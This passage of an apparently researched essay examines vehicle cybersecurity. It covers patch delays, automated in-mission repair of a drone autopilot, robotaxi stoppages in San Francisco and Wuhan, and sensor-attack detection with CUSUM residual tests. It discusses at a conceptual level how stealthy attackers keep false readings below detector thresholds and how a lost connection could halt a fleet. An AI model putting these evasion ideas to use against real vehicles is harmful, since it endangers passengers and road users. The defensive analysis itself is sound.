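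The fastest remedy was a network block rather than a patch. According to Stellantis North America's *Statement*, the company blocked remote access to certain vehicle systems within the mobile phone network on 23 July 2015, two days after the demonstration became public. Neither owners nor dealers had to do anything. A temporary filter like this can protect a whole fleet at once, including cars whose owners ignore recall letters, and it avoids re-testing the vehicle's software because nothing in the vehicle changes.

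A network filter works only if the attack passes through a network that the carmaker or a partner controls. PerfektBlue connects directly to the car from a few metres away, so there is nowhere outside the car to put a filter. A filter inside the car might be simpler to test than a full patch, but installing it would still require an update. A filter also leaves the flaw in place, so an attacker who finds another way in can still exploit it. Fiat Chrysler carried out the recall even though the network block was already working.

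### Whether attackers get there first

In corporate IT, attackers often exploit a flaw before its patch comes out. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) presents findings from break-ins that Google's security company Mandiant investigated in 2025. Mandiant estimates the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning attackers started using a flaw on average a week before its patch existed. If the same were true of cars, even instant delivery of a patch would come too late for the first victims.

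There are good reasons not to apply this figure to cars. It comes from company networks, where the targets include routers and remote-access systems. It also covers only flaws that attackers exploited, which are a minority of those researchers find. The average can also mislead. If attackers exploited nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean would be minus seven days, even though nine of the ten patches came out before the attacks. Still, Kutscher describes exploitation before a patch as routine, so the average probably does not depend on a few extreme cases.

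By contrast, Volkswagen knew of no abuse of PerfektBlue, although attackers had more than a year to exploit it before its publication. Fiat Chrysler likewise knew of no injuries from the Jeep flaw. Criminals who break into company networks usually want money, and crashing cars is not an obvious way to get it. But two cases are little evidence, and an attack on a car might be mistaken for an accident or a malfunction. Kutscher mentions intruders who went unnoticed for nearly 400 days on network devices that cannot run the usual monitoring tools. Many control units in cars cannot run those tools either.

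AI is likely to speed up finding flaws and writing fixes much more than the carmaker's work of identifying the affected models, testing them and getting owners to install the update. The number of known flaws awaiting a patch is, on average, the number found per month multiplied by the months each one takes to fix. If researchers find ten a month in a carmaker's vehicles and each takes 13 months to fix, an average of 130 are awaiting a patch at any time. Doubling the rate of discovery doubles the backlog to 260 unless the other stages also get faster.

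A carmaker could start on that backlog by fixing the flaws that an attacker can reach remotely and that lead to driving functions. Regulation 155 allows this because it requires mitigation only of flaws that need a response. The remaining flaws could still be dangerous, because attackers can combine several minor ones, which makes it harder to guess which they will use. AI may help them combine flaws. Kutscher reports that attackers already use AI to work faster, and describes malicious programs that consult language models while they run, although Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches.

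### What faster updates can achieve

Over-the-air updates shorten only delivery and installation. Even if every affected car had installed the PerfektBlue fix as soon as its maker released it, customers of the carmaker that still had no patches in June 2025 would have waited at least 13 months from the first report. An up-to-date list of all supplier software in each model would probably have helped them more than over-the-air updates. Regulation 156 requires carmakers to keep such records for type-approved systems, but those systems may not include the infotainment unit.

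A carmaker that can update every car within a day can also spread a serious error that quickly, and so can an attacker who takes over the update system. UNECE lists both tampering with updates and blocking legitimate ones among the threats that carmakers must consider. A carmaker can limit the damage by updating a small group of cars first and watching for problems, but the rest of the fleet then stays vulnerable for longer.

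### Automated repair during a mission

A more radical way to save time is to let the vehicle write its own patch. Leach, Timperley and colleagues, in *START*, describe a system that does this for ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that more than a million drones and other vehicles have used. It works as follows:

1. Before the mission, a tool rewrites the autopilot program so that its parts sit in unpredictable places in memory, and adds checks that stop some attacks outright.
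2. During the mission, monitors compare the drone's movements and some of the autopilot's internal values with a model of a normal flight.
3. After an alarm, the drone loiters, meaning that it stays in the same area, while the system replays the logged commands in a simulator to reproduce the attack.
4. The system compares the lines of code that ran during the attack with those that run on a normal mission, which narrows down where the flaw might be.
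5. It creates possible patches by deleting, swapping or replacing lines there, or by adding lines from elsewhere in the same file. A patch passes if the simulated drone withstands the attack and still completes its test missions.
6. The drone installs the first patch that passes and resumes its mission. Human developers can choose a better one later.

A separate team planted 14 flaws in the autopilot and attacked each one in simulation, ten times per combination of defences. The monitors detected all 14 attacks. The system repaired 11 of the flaws, one of them only in some runs, and the drone completed its mission in 12 of the 14 scenarios. In the eight scenarios with reported times, the search for a patch took 35 to 297 seconds, with a median of 72.

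The search, together with preparation, locating the flaw and recompiling the program, takes just under nine minutes. The system can do about six minutes of this work before the mission. These times come from a powerful 32-core computer, not the kind a small drone carries. Leach and colleagues expect a drone to loiter for about ten minutes, which would use roughly two-thirds of a consumer drone's battery. They consider this more practical for ground vehicles and for industrial or military drones.

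An earlier test of the same approach used a real vehicle. The University of Virginia's *Trusted and Resilient Mission Operation* (2019), the project's final report, describes a small rover with two onboard computers. One drove the rover and the other monitored it. After an alarm, the second computer took over, steered the rover to a safe place and searched for a patch. Within 15 minutes, and without outside computing power, the rover produced a patch for every flaw the attacking team had planted in it. The second computer is essential to this design because a search that takes a minute or more is too slow to protect a car that an attacker can push out of its lane in about a second. Automated repair therefore needs another defence to keep the vehicle safe while it works.

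The system also depends heavily on the tests. In one scenario, the flaw was in the code that handles requests to change the drone's settings, and the system fixed it by disabling the drone's ability to respond to those requests. The patch passed because no test mission needed that function. In another, the system replaced a faulty calculation with a harmless but unrelated command to send a status report. A person reviewing the patches would probably reject both, but the drone would already have flown with one of them. To reduce the reviewers' work, the researchers grouped patches that made the program behave similarly, which cut the number to inspect by 40 to 45%.

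A language model that understands what the code is for might write better patches than a program that shuffles existing lines. But someone would still have to show that the patched vehicle is safe in situations the tests don't cover, and a car faces many more of these than a drone flying between fixed points. A car that rewrites its own steering software on the road is also hard to reconcile with Regulation 156, under which the carmaker has to record that each update passed validation and may need approval for it. Carmakers might more realistically use automated repair themselves, since it could give their engineers a draft patch within minutes. That would save time on writing the fix, but most of the delay in patching PerfektBlue came after the fix existed.

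### Attacks that leave nothing to patch

A patch that reaches every vehicle removes the flaw permanently, so attackers who know about the flaw gain nothing from it. A defence that only limits the damage would have to work in every attack. Patching is therefore worth doing even when it takes months, but it cannot help against a flaw nobody has found, and it comes too late for an attack already under way. Mathematical verification can eliminate some flaws before the vehicle goes on sale.

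Some attacks, such as false satellite signals or sound aimed at a gyroscope, exploit no software flaw. START would probably fail against them because the autopilot runs much the same lines of code during the attack as on a normal flight, so comparing the two runs would not show where to make a repair. START's threat model covers only attackers who hijack the software.

UNECE includes false satellite messages and interference with sensors in the list of threats that carmakers have to assess, so they cannot ignore these attacks just because there is no bug to fix. A software update can help, for example by making the car compare its satellite position with the distance its wheels have covered, or by installing camera software retrained on altered road signs. Such changes are closer to a redesign than to a repair, and they need extensive testing because the new check can raise false alarms in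 normal traffic and the retrained software may make new mistakes. If the car has no independent measurement to compare with the false one, it needs another sensor, which a software update cannot add.

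## When stopping the vehicle is itself dangerous

If there is no patch, or nothing to patch, the other standard response is to take the machine out of service. An administrator can switch off an office computer, but a moving car first has to stop somewhere, often with passengers inside and other drivers close behind.

When an automated vehicle cannot continue its trip, it must reach a stable state, usually a stop, that engineers call the minimal risk condition. The term appears in SAE J3016, the engineering standard that sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 3, a person in the car has to take over when prompted, while at Level 4 the system must reach a minimal risk condition without human help. Robotaxis need Level 4 because they have nobody at the wheel.

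"Minimal" risk means the lowest risk the car can achieve in the circumstances, which can still be high. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith describes a four-year effort to add a minimum standard that a stop must meet to qualify as minimal risk. Smith says that a car that pauses in a busy lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in Level 3.

### Where a car can stop

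A car that cannot finish its trip can brake in its lane, pull over, or drive on to a safer place such as a car park. Reaching a safer place requires more of the car's equipment to work, and for longer.

| Choice | What has to work | Attacks that can rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | Brakes, and steering for a few seconds | False commands to the brakes or steering |
| Pull over | Brakes, steering, a planner, and sensors that cover the sides and rear | False commands, false images or lidar returns, a false position, malicious code in the planner |
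| Drive to a safe place | The whole driving system, for minutes | Almost any attack that lasts |

A car braking from 108 km/h at a moderate 4 m/s² takes 7.5 seconds and about 113 metres to stop. Over that distance, it could follow a path planned before its cameras became unreliable, but it could not safely change lanes because it could not detect traffic alongside. An attack on the sensors therefore tends to leave stopping in its lane as the car's only option, and that is often the worst place to stop. Controllers that can steer for a while without the suspect sensor would give the car more options.

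None of the three choices needs a connection to the outside world unless designers have the car consult a person. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) describes how this works at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. When a car is unsure how to proceed, it contacts a remote operator, who can advise it on the safest action but does not drive it. If the car will not move without that advice, an attacker who blocks the connection can hold it in place even when all its sensors are working.

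### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Two large robotaxi stoppages, neither shown to be an attack, give some idea of what happens when many cars stop at once. The first began with a fire at an electricity substation in San Francisco. According to Fortune, the fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, and traffic lights across the city went dark.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes they also ask a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, some lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood at junctions while they waited. At about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service and stepped up efforts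 to park the cars or call them back to the depot.

The trouble probably came from a queue of requests to remote operators. Darkness alone does not explain it, because the lights had been dark for hours before it started. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. Suppose all 70 are working and each request takes a minute. If 65 requests arrive each minute, hardly any car waits long. If 80 arrive, the queue grows by ten cars a minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting, the last of which will wait over four minutes. Smith adds that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can make the delays spiral. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, so operators may have needed to free them in a particular order.

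Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have counted stops as cars. Waymo notes that the total also includes stops in ordinary congestion. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

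The most serious known effect was on the emergency services. According to SFCTA's summary of a public hearing in March 2026, at least three cars directly hindered them. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. KQED reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. The hearing summary mentions no collisions or injuries involving the stopped cars.

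Waymo did not tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company had at first also withheld the number of stops, citing trade secrets. Waymo published the number three weeks later.

Outside experts at first suspected that the power cut had knocked out the mobile network. Waymo attributed the problem to too many requests. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He blamed the company's management of its operations and thought it should have suspended service as soon as the problems began.

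Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This should prevent another such backlog. However, the blackout marking needs protection, because a false one would make cars less cautious at junctions.

Similar jams have continued for other reasons. San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards after gridlock involving Waymo cars on 4 July 2026 (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused service again when several cars could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

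### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The second stoppage involved Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu. Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that Wuhan police began receiving calls about blocked roads at 8:57 p.m. According to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped. Some were on ring roads, including elevated sections with fast traffic.

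*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an interview with a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated part of the Third Ring Road. The doors opened, but the passenger stayed inside because of the fast traffic. Customer service did not answer calls, and after about 30 minutes a recorded message gave a "network issue" as the cause. The journey, which normally takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours.

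Passengers had different experiences with the emergency button. One told reporters that the system repeatedly cut off the call and that getting through to the ordinary helpline took more than 20 attempts, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Another reached an employee within seconds and got out, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

Police said that nobody was hurt. Wang mentions videos of stopped robotaxis that other vehicles had rear-ended, and 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published 100 days after the event, refers to several such collisions. There seems to be no official count.

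The official explanation, a suspected "system failure", is vague. 凤凰网 attributes the stoppage to a break in communication between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered the cars' minimal-risk strategy and made them stop where they were. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown was more likely than a fault in the driving software because so many cars had stopped at the same time. Neither Baidu nor the authorities have confirmed this.

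One detail in Wang's interview supports this, namely that the passenger's car moved off the main carriageway once the emergency call system responded. If that is accurate, the car could still steer and find the roadside, at least by then, but had lacked an instruction to do so. Its fallback would then have been worse than its equipment allowed.

On 2 April, the city's transport bureau promised to publish the results of its investigation. Five months later, Baidu had not disclosed the cause or its remedies, according to 金融科技日报. But it had added network faults, lost communications, power failures and hacking to the list of risks that passengers accept when they book. Cars returned to a few outlying districts in August. In late November, 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) quoted local authorities as saying that Apollo Go was running road tests to prepare for a phased return to commercial service.

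### Stopping as the attacker's goal

An attacker who wants to crash a car has to get past limits on its commands, and perhaps an independent emergency brake as well. An attacker who only wants to stop it can cause any failure that the safety system handles by stopping the car. The security of this response therefore depends on how hard those failures are to cause. Corrupting a brake computer takes skill and access, but interrupting a mobile connection can be much easier. A detector prone to false alarms would give the attacker another way to trigger a stop.

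Stopping is more dangerous when many cars share the same trigger. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a one-in-1,000 chance of stopping in any given hour. If the causes are independent, about one car stops every hour, and other drivers go round it. If all the cars depend on a single service that fails with the same probability, the average number of stops is unchanged, but all 1,000 cars stop in the same hour, about once every 1,000 hours. Tow trucks, remote operators and telephone lines can easily handle one car an hour, but 1,000 stops at once would overwhelm all of them. A company that tracks only the average number of stops per car would not notice the difference.

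An attacker would not need access to the cars to stop many of them at once. In San Francisco, a power cut did so, and there was too little human attention available to deal with them. The operator's ability to halt its fleet could have the same effect. Koopman's advice to suspend service early depends on such a command, so a company can't sensibly do without it, but it can have the cars park when they receive it instead of stopping where they are.

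Criminals also have a plausible motive to stop a fleet, because doing so offers a more obvious route to extortion than crashing cars. The Wuhan cars were stuck for hours, but the citywide suspension lasted four months. Bloomberg reported that China had also stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could not add robotaxis or expand into new cities during the freeze, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*, though Reuters could not verify Bloomberg's report. Permits had resumed by July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). A company facing losses like these might well pay to avoid a second stoppage.

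Ignoring a lost connection and carrying on is the wrong response if an intruder who already controls part of the car has cut the connection to keep the operator from intervening. A reasonable compromise would be for the car to begin an unhurried search for a place to pull over when it loses its connection, and to stop sooner if there are also signs of tampering.

### Why a stop is often right

The energy of a collision with something stationary ahead grows with the square of the car's speed, so slowing from 50 to 25 km/h removes three-quarters of it and stopping removes all of it. In a rear-end collision, the energy depends on the difference in speed between the two cars. If traffic is moving at 80 km/h and one car slows to 50, a car that hits it from behind closes at 30 km/h. If the car ahead has stopped, the closing speed is 80 km/h and the energy is about seven times as great. Stopping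 is therefore a good default on a slow city street but a poor one on a ring road, which fits the reports of rear-end collisions in Wuhan.

Stopping is also easier to verify than any alternative. Engineers have to show that the brakes will bring the car to rest from any speed it can reach, and that the car will stay roughly in its lane until then. A small, separate computer can stop the car with little software, which gives an attacker less to exploit. To justify driving on, engineers would have to show that a partly compromised car can handle whatever it meets, without knowing in advance which part the attacker has compromised.

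The San Francisco figures do not show that stops are usually harmful. Three cars are known to have hindered emergency services, against 1,593 stops, or about 0.2%. The true share is probably higher, since the city may not have heard of every case. The figure also ignores ordinary traffic delays and includes some routine stops that would have hindered nobody. Still, the evidence from both cities is mainly against stopping many cars at once in live lanes when help is slow to arrive, and a single car whose sensors cannot be relied on should usually stop.

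### Drones, aircraft and surgical robots

A multirotor drone falls if it switches off its motors. The closest it can come to stopping is to hover, which drains the battery. Hovering also requires sound estimates of tilt and position, and a sensor attack may corrupt both estimates. The drone can land immediately, but there may be a road or a crowd below.

An aeroplane cannot hover, because its wings need airspeed to hold it up. Its minimal risk condition is to be stopped on a runway, and over an ocean the nearest runway may be more than an hour away. Its flight controls must therefore be fail-operational, meaning they keep working, perhaps in reduced form, after a part has failed or been compromised.

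A surgical robot can freeze instantly and hold its arms in place, but the patient's condition may still get worse, for example if the surgeon was about to control bleeding. Most of these robots follow a surgeon's hand movements and have little autonomy, so the danger depends largely on where the surgeon is. A surgeon in the room can withdraw the instruments and finish the operation by hand. If the surgeon is operating from another city, someone at the bedside must be able to do the same.

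A stopped car is physically stable, unlike either aircraft, but a robotaxi usually has nobody beside it who can take over.

### Rules on fallback behaviour

Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports renewed calls for stricter regulation after the San Francisco blackout. A 2024 California law already addressed part of the problem. According to KQED, it required operators to provide, by 1 July 2026, a telephone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. Such a line would have helped the dispatcher who waited 53 minutes, but it does not help a car choose where to stop, and the company has to keep enough staff available for emergencies in which everyone calls at once.

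China has gone further by regulating the car's own behaviour. Its mandatory standard GB 44721-2026 covers Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles and takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to 央视新闻's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). The standard requires an automated car to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human, and specifies when the car must begin its minimal-risk strategy and how to carry it out. Inspectors will check the manufacturer's processes and safety documents, and independent laboratories will test the cars on tracks, on roads and in simulation.

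The version of the standard submitted for approval in June 2026 addressed the suspected cause of the Wuhan stoppage. According to 凤凰网, it required a car to handle the situation with its onboard systems when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. The ministry's summary of the final standard mentions the rules on minimal-risk strategies but not this clause. A laboratory could test compliance simply by cutting the connection on a test track and watching where the car goes.

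UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping with a driver on board. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car may stop in its own lane, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². In June 2026 the UN approved a global technical regulation for automated driving systems, whose drafting China led. It binds manufacturers only in countries that write it into law. The Chinese ministry describes its own standard as consistent with the core requirements of this regulation but more detailed for Level 3 and Level 4.

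Requiring cars to cope on their own takes away what may be an attacker's easiest way to stop a whole fleet. It also makes each car more dependent on its own sensors and computers, which an attacker can also target. If its connection is down and its cameras are giving false images, a car that meets the standard might still have no better option than to brake in its lane.

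## Detecting an attack without knowing what it looks like

A car can brake, pull over or ignore a sensor's false readings only after something on board has raised an alarm. A late alarm leaves less time to diagnose the attack and regain control. If the attack is unforeseen, the detector also has to work without a description of it.

### Signatures and physical consistency

A signature detector looks for known attack patterns, such as a particular sequence of network messages, so it misses new ones. Akowuah and Kong, in *Real-Time Adaptive Sensor Attack Detection in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe such detectors as fast and say they raise few false alarms. According to Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, the list of patterns needs frequent updates. In a car, those updates may face some of the same delays as patches.

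A consistency detector uses only a model of how the vehicle normally moves, so it doesn't need a list of known attacks. Suppose a car's wheels show that it travelled 20 metres in the last second, while its satellite receiver shows 26. At least one reading is wrong, whatever caused the discrepancy.

Engineers can derive the model from the laws of physics or fit it to recordings of normal driving. Akowuah and Kong used recordings to train a neural network on groups of sensors whose readings rise and fall together, such as wheel speed, engine speed and engine torque. The network predicts each sensor's next reading from the group's recent readings. Fitting a model to recordings requires little knowledge of the car's mechanics, but the model may predict badly in situations the recordings don't contain.

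### From prediction to alarm

Detection then takes four steps, which the car repeats many times a second:

1. The model predicts the next state of the vehicle, and from it what the sensor should report.
2. The detector subtracts the prediction from the actual measurement. The difference is the residual, *r*.
3. It adds the size of the residual to a running total, after deducting an allowance for normal noise.
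4. It raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

Some detectors skip the third step and raise an alarm whenever a single residual is too large. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, found that most earlier work used such "stateless" tests, which overlook small errors that persist. The usual alternative is the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM:

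*S*(*k*) = max(0, *S*(*k*−1) + |*r*(*k*)| − *b*)

Here *S*(*k*) is the running total after sample *k*, and *b* is the allowance for noise. Engineers set *b* above the average size of the residual in normal operation, so that the total keeps falling back to zero. After an alarm, the detector resets the total to zero.

Suppose *b* is 0.1 metres and the threshold is 0.5 metres. If an attack causes a steady residual of 0.3 metres, the total grows by 0.2 metres with each sample and triggers the alarm at the third, when it reaches 0.6 metres. At 20 samples a second, that takes 0.15 seconds. A stateless test with the same threshold would never detect this attack, because no single residual reaches 0.5 metres. A steady residual of 0.15 metres adds only 0.05 metres each time and triggers the alarm at the eleventh sample. A steady residual of 0.1 metres adds nothing to the total, so it never triggers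 the alarm.

### Detection delay and false alarms

A lower threshold detects attacks earlier but causes more false alarms the rest of the time, as *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) explains. Collecting more evidence before each decision reduces false alarms but delays detection. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) warns that a test over a long period reacts slowly and can miss attacks that do immediate harm.

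Akowuah and Kong measured this trade-off on about two and a half hours of recordings from a real passenger car, sampled 20 times a second. They inserted ten-second runs of false readings and tried different values of *b*, which they call the drift parameter. The table shows the delay before the alarm.

| Allowance *b* | Fixed error added to readings | Old readings replayed | Readings arriving 10 s late |
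|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 s | 0.42 s | 2.21 s |
| 0.5 | 0.53 s | 2.24 s | 2.48 s |
| 0.8 | 1.40 s | 4.63 s | 2.76 s |

The detector missed no attacks when *b* was in this range. With *b* at zero it raised very many false alarms, and above 0.8 it began to miss attacks. The team put the false readings into the recordings afterwards, so the car never reacted to them. The experiment therefore measures how fast the detector was but doesn't show whether the car would have stayed safe.

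These differences matter for steering because, in the sharper of the two swerves calculated earlier, the car has about 0.55 seconds before it can no longer stay in its lane. A steering detector as quick as the best result in the table would use 0.3 seconds and a backup channel like BMW's another 0.2, leaving about 0.05 seconds for diagnosis. With *b* at 0.5, the alarm would come too late for the backup to keep the car in its lane.

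False-alarm rates are easy to misread. A detector that makes 20 decisions a second makes 72,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% would mean 72 false alarms an hour. Urbina and colleagues therefore prefer to state the average time between false alarms.

Suppose a much better detector raises one false alarm per 1,000 hours of driving. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis that each drive ten hours a day would then have 30 false alarms a day. If a real attack happens once in a million hours and the detector catches every one, there are still 1,000 false alarms for each real attack, so any alarm an operator sees is almost certainly false.

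Even this rate allows only one mistake in 72 million decisions, which a few hours of recordings can't confirm. A single alarm should therefore trigger only a response that does little harm if the alarm is false. Leaving a larger gap to the vehicle ahead would usually qualify, but stopping in a fast lane would not. Urbina and colleagues consider the response to alarms one of the biggest open problems, and argue that a false alarm must never put the system in an unsafe state.

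### Attackers who stay below the threshold

A stealthy attack is designed to stay below the detector's alarm threshold. Urbina and colleagues assume the worst case, an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and who adapts whenever the defender changes them. By definition, the detector never catches this attacker, but it can still limit how fast the damage grows, because the attacker has to keep the false readings close to plausible motion. The researchers therefore judge a detector by how far a hidden attacker can push the system per unit of time, for a given average time between false alarms.

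The cumulative-sum rule gives such a limit. If there has been no alarm after *n* samples, the residuals cannot add up to more than the threshold plus *n* times *b*, which is 0.5 + 0.1*n* metres in the example above. If each prediction starts from the previous reading, which may itself be false, the residuals can accumulate into an equally large error in the car's position. A car in the middle of its lane has 0.9 metres on each side, and the limit reaches 0.9 metres after four samples, or 0.2 seconds. The car would take longer than that to move that far sideways, so this detector hardly restrains a hidden attacker.

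With *b* and the threshold both ten times smaller, the same error takes at least 80 samples, or four seconds, to build up. But the average prediction error in normal driving must then stay below one centimetre, or false alarms become constant. Another way to tighten the limit is to predict the car's position independently, from its wheels and steering alone. The residual then shows the whole accumulated error, not just the latest addition. These predictions slowly drift, however, so the car has to correct them from time to time, perhaps with the same sensor it is trying to check.

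Urbina and colleagues tested their approach on a room-sized water treatment plant. A simple linear model with a cumulative-sum test detected all the first attacks they tried on the acidity control. They then simulated the adaptive attacker's best strategy in the same plant. Against a linear model, this attacker could make the water acidic enough to damage the equipment in under three minutes without triggering an alarm. Against the best nonlinear model, this took over five minutes. A detector that catches every attack in a test may therefore give little protection against an attacker who knows how it works.

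In another part of the plant, the attacker tried to make a tank overflow. The cumulative-sum test prevented a spill during hidden attacks averaging 40 minutes, with one false alarm every 170 minutes. A stateless test prevented a spill only at settings that caused far more false alarms. An alarm every 170 minutes may be acceptable in a plant with operators on duty, but the same rate per car in a fleet of 3,000 cars on the road would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. The experiments support the claim that a detector can limit the damage from hidden attacks, but they do not show that such a sensitive detector would be practical in cars.

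*On the Performance Degradation of Cyber-Physical Systems under Stealthy Integrity Attacks* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2016) treats an attack as a constrained control problem, in which the attacker tries to disturb the system without setting off the alarm. An earlier version, *Integrity Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, uses this approach to characterise all the states that a hidden attacker can bring about, as a measure of the system's resilience. If all those states are safe, for example if the car stays in its lane, an undetected attack does no serious harm. Designers could calculate these states before selling the vehicle, but the method assumes a linear system, so the result for a real car would be approximate.

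False alarms also make attacks easier to hide. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes attacks that cause no alarms from attacks that cause them only as often as normal operation does. An operator used to 30 false alarms a day would have no reason to suspect the second kind.

The limits on hidden damage disappear if the attacker controls every sensor and actuator. Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker can report exactly the readings the model predicts while steering the system anywhere. Akowuah and Kong consider even a partial version of this attack difficult, because the attacker needs different equipment for each type of sensor and has to preserve the normal relationships between their readings. The equipment is an obstacle to attacks from outside the car, but malicious code on a computer that handles all the sensor data would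 not need it.

Attacks on actuators are harder to hide because the attacker cannot predict exactly how the machine will respond. In simulations of a power grid, Urbina and colleagues also found that a controller that reacts to accumulated as well as current error eventually cancelled the effect of a hidden actuator attack, although the temporary disturbance could be large. The controller did not protect against false sensor readings in this way.

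### Sensitivity that depends on the time left

A fixed detector setting has to work both on an empty road and close behind a lorry. Akowuah and Kong propose adjusting the setting as the car drives. At 72 km/h, an obstacle 50 metres ahead is 2.5 seconds away, while one 200 metres ahead is ten seconds away. In the second case, the detector has time to collect more evidence and raise fewer false alarms.

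The system estimates how soon the vehicle could become unsafe, based on the fastest changes in each sensor's past readings. It then looks up a value of *b* that triggers the alarm before this deadline. In measurements with a fixed error, *b* could be as high as 0.7 for a one-second deadline and 0.4 for a half-second deadline. In a comparison with a detector that used a fixed time window, all the attacks began five seconds before the deadline. Both detectors detected every attack, but only the adaptive one did so before the deadline.

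*Adaptive Window-Based Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) varies the length of the window instead of *b*, and tests the system in simulators and on a small autonomous vehicle. In the *Optimal Thresholds* simulations, thresholds that changed with the expected damage led to smaller losses than fixed ones.

Akowuah and Kong's deadline is too late, though. They define it as the time when the vehicle may enter an unsafe state, so a detector that only just meets it leaves no time to diagnose the attack and regain control. A usable deadline would have to subtract the time both take. In dense traffic, a car is nearly always close to something, so the detector would stay at its most sensitive, and sudden braking after a false alarm could cause a collision. And if the car measures the distance ahead with a sensor that the attacker has falsified, it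 may overestimate the time it has left and make the detector less sensitive during the attack.

*Grounds for Suspicion* (2021), a study of industrial control systems, describes a method that doesn't wait for evidence of an attack. The method calculates how soon a hidden attack could cause damage if one were under way, and issues a warning when that time gets short. A car could respond by slowing down or leaving a larger gap to the vehicle ahead, which would give it more time whether or not there was an attacker. This seems a good use of an uncertain warning, because the response does little harm if nothing is wrong.

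### Intrusion detection on the vehicle's network

Detectors can also monitor the messages between a car's control units. Each message on a CAN network carries an identifier for its type and up to eight bytes of data. *CAN We Trust Your Results?* (Koltai, Ács and Gazdag, 2026) divides attacks on the network into three types: adding false messages, silencing a control unit, and silencing a unit while imitating it. Added messages usually disturb the timing of messages. An imitation can leave the timing almost unchanged, so detecting it requires examining the data in the messages or the electrical properties of the signal.

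Most recent detectors use machine learning, and many learn only from normal traffic, so in principle they need no examples of attacks. *Behavioral Residualization for Unsupervised Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN Networks* (Hegde, Reddy and Sheelavant, 2026) applies residuals to messages. Its detector calculates 14 statistics for each identifier, such as the time between messages and the variety of their contents, and measures how far each statistic is from its normal value.

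The detector was tested on recordings from two real vehicles. It caught at least 99% of the attacks that falsified a particular signal, such as the engine speed, and on one of the vehicles it did so within about a millisecond. It did much worse on other types of attack. It caught about 1% when an attacker flooded the network with messages under an unfamiliar identifier, and 34% when messages with random contents appeared under many identifiers in the second vehicle. A simple rule that rejects unfamiliar identifiers catches the floods, but the detector's failure on them shows that a detector with no list of attacks can still miss whole classes of them.

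False alarms are a bigger obstacle. For targeted attacks on the second vehicle, Hegde and colleagues report false-positive rates of 2 to 5%. At 2%, a detector making 1,000 decisions a second would raise 20 false alarms every second. The detector could wait for several suspicious results in a row, or use a stricter threshold, but either change would delay alarms or miss more attacks.

### Unfamiliar attacks and unfamiliar cars

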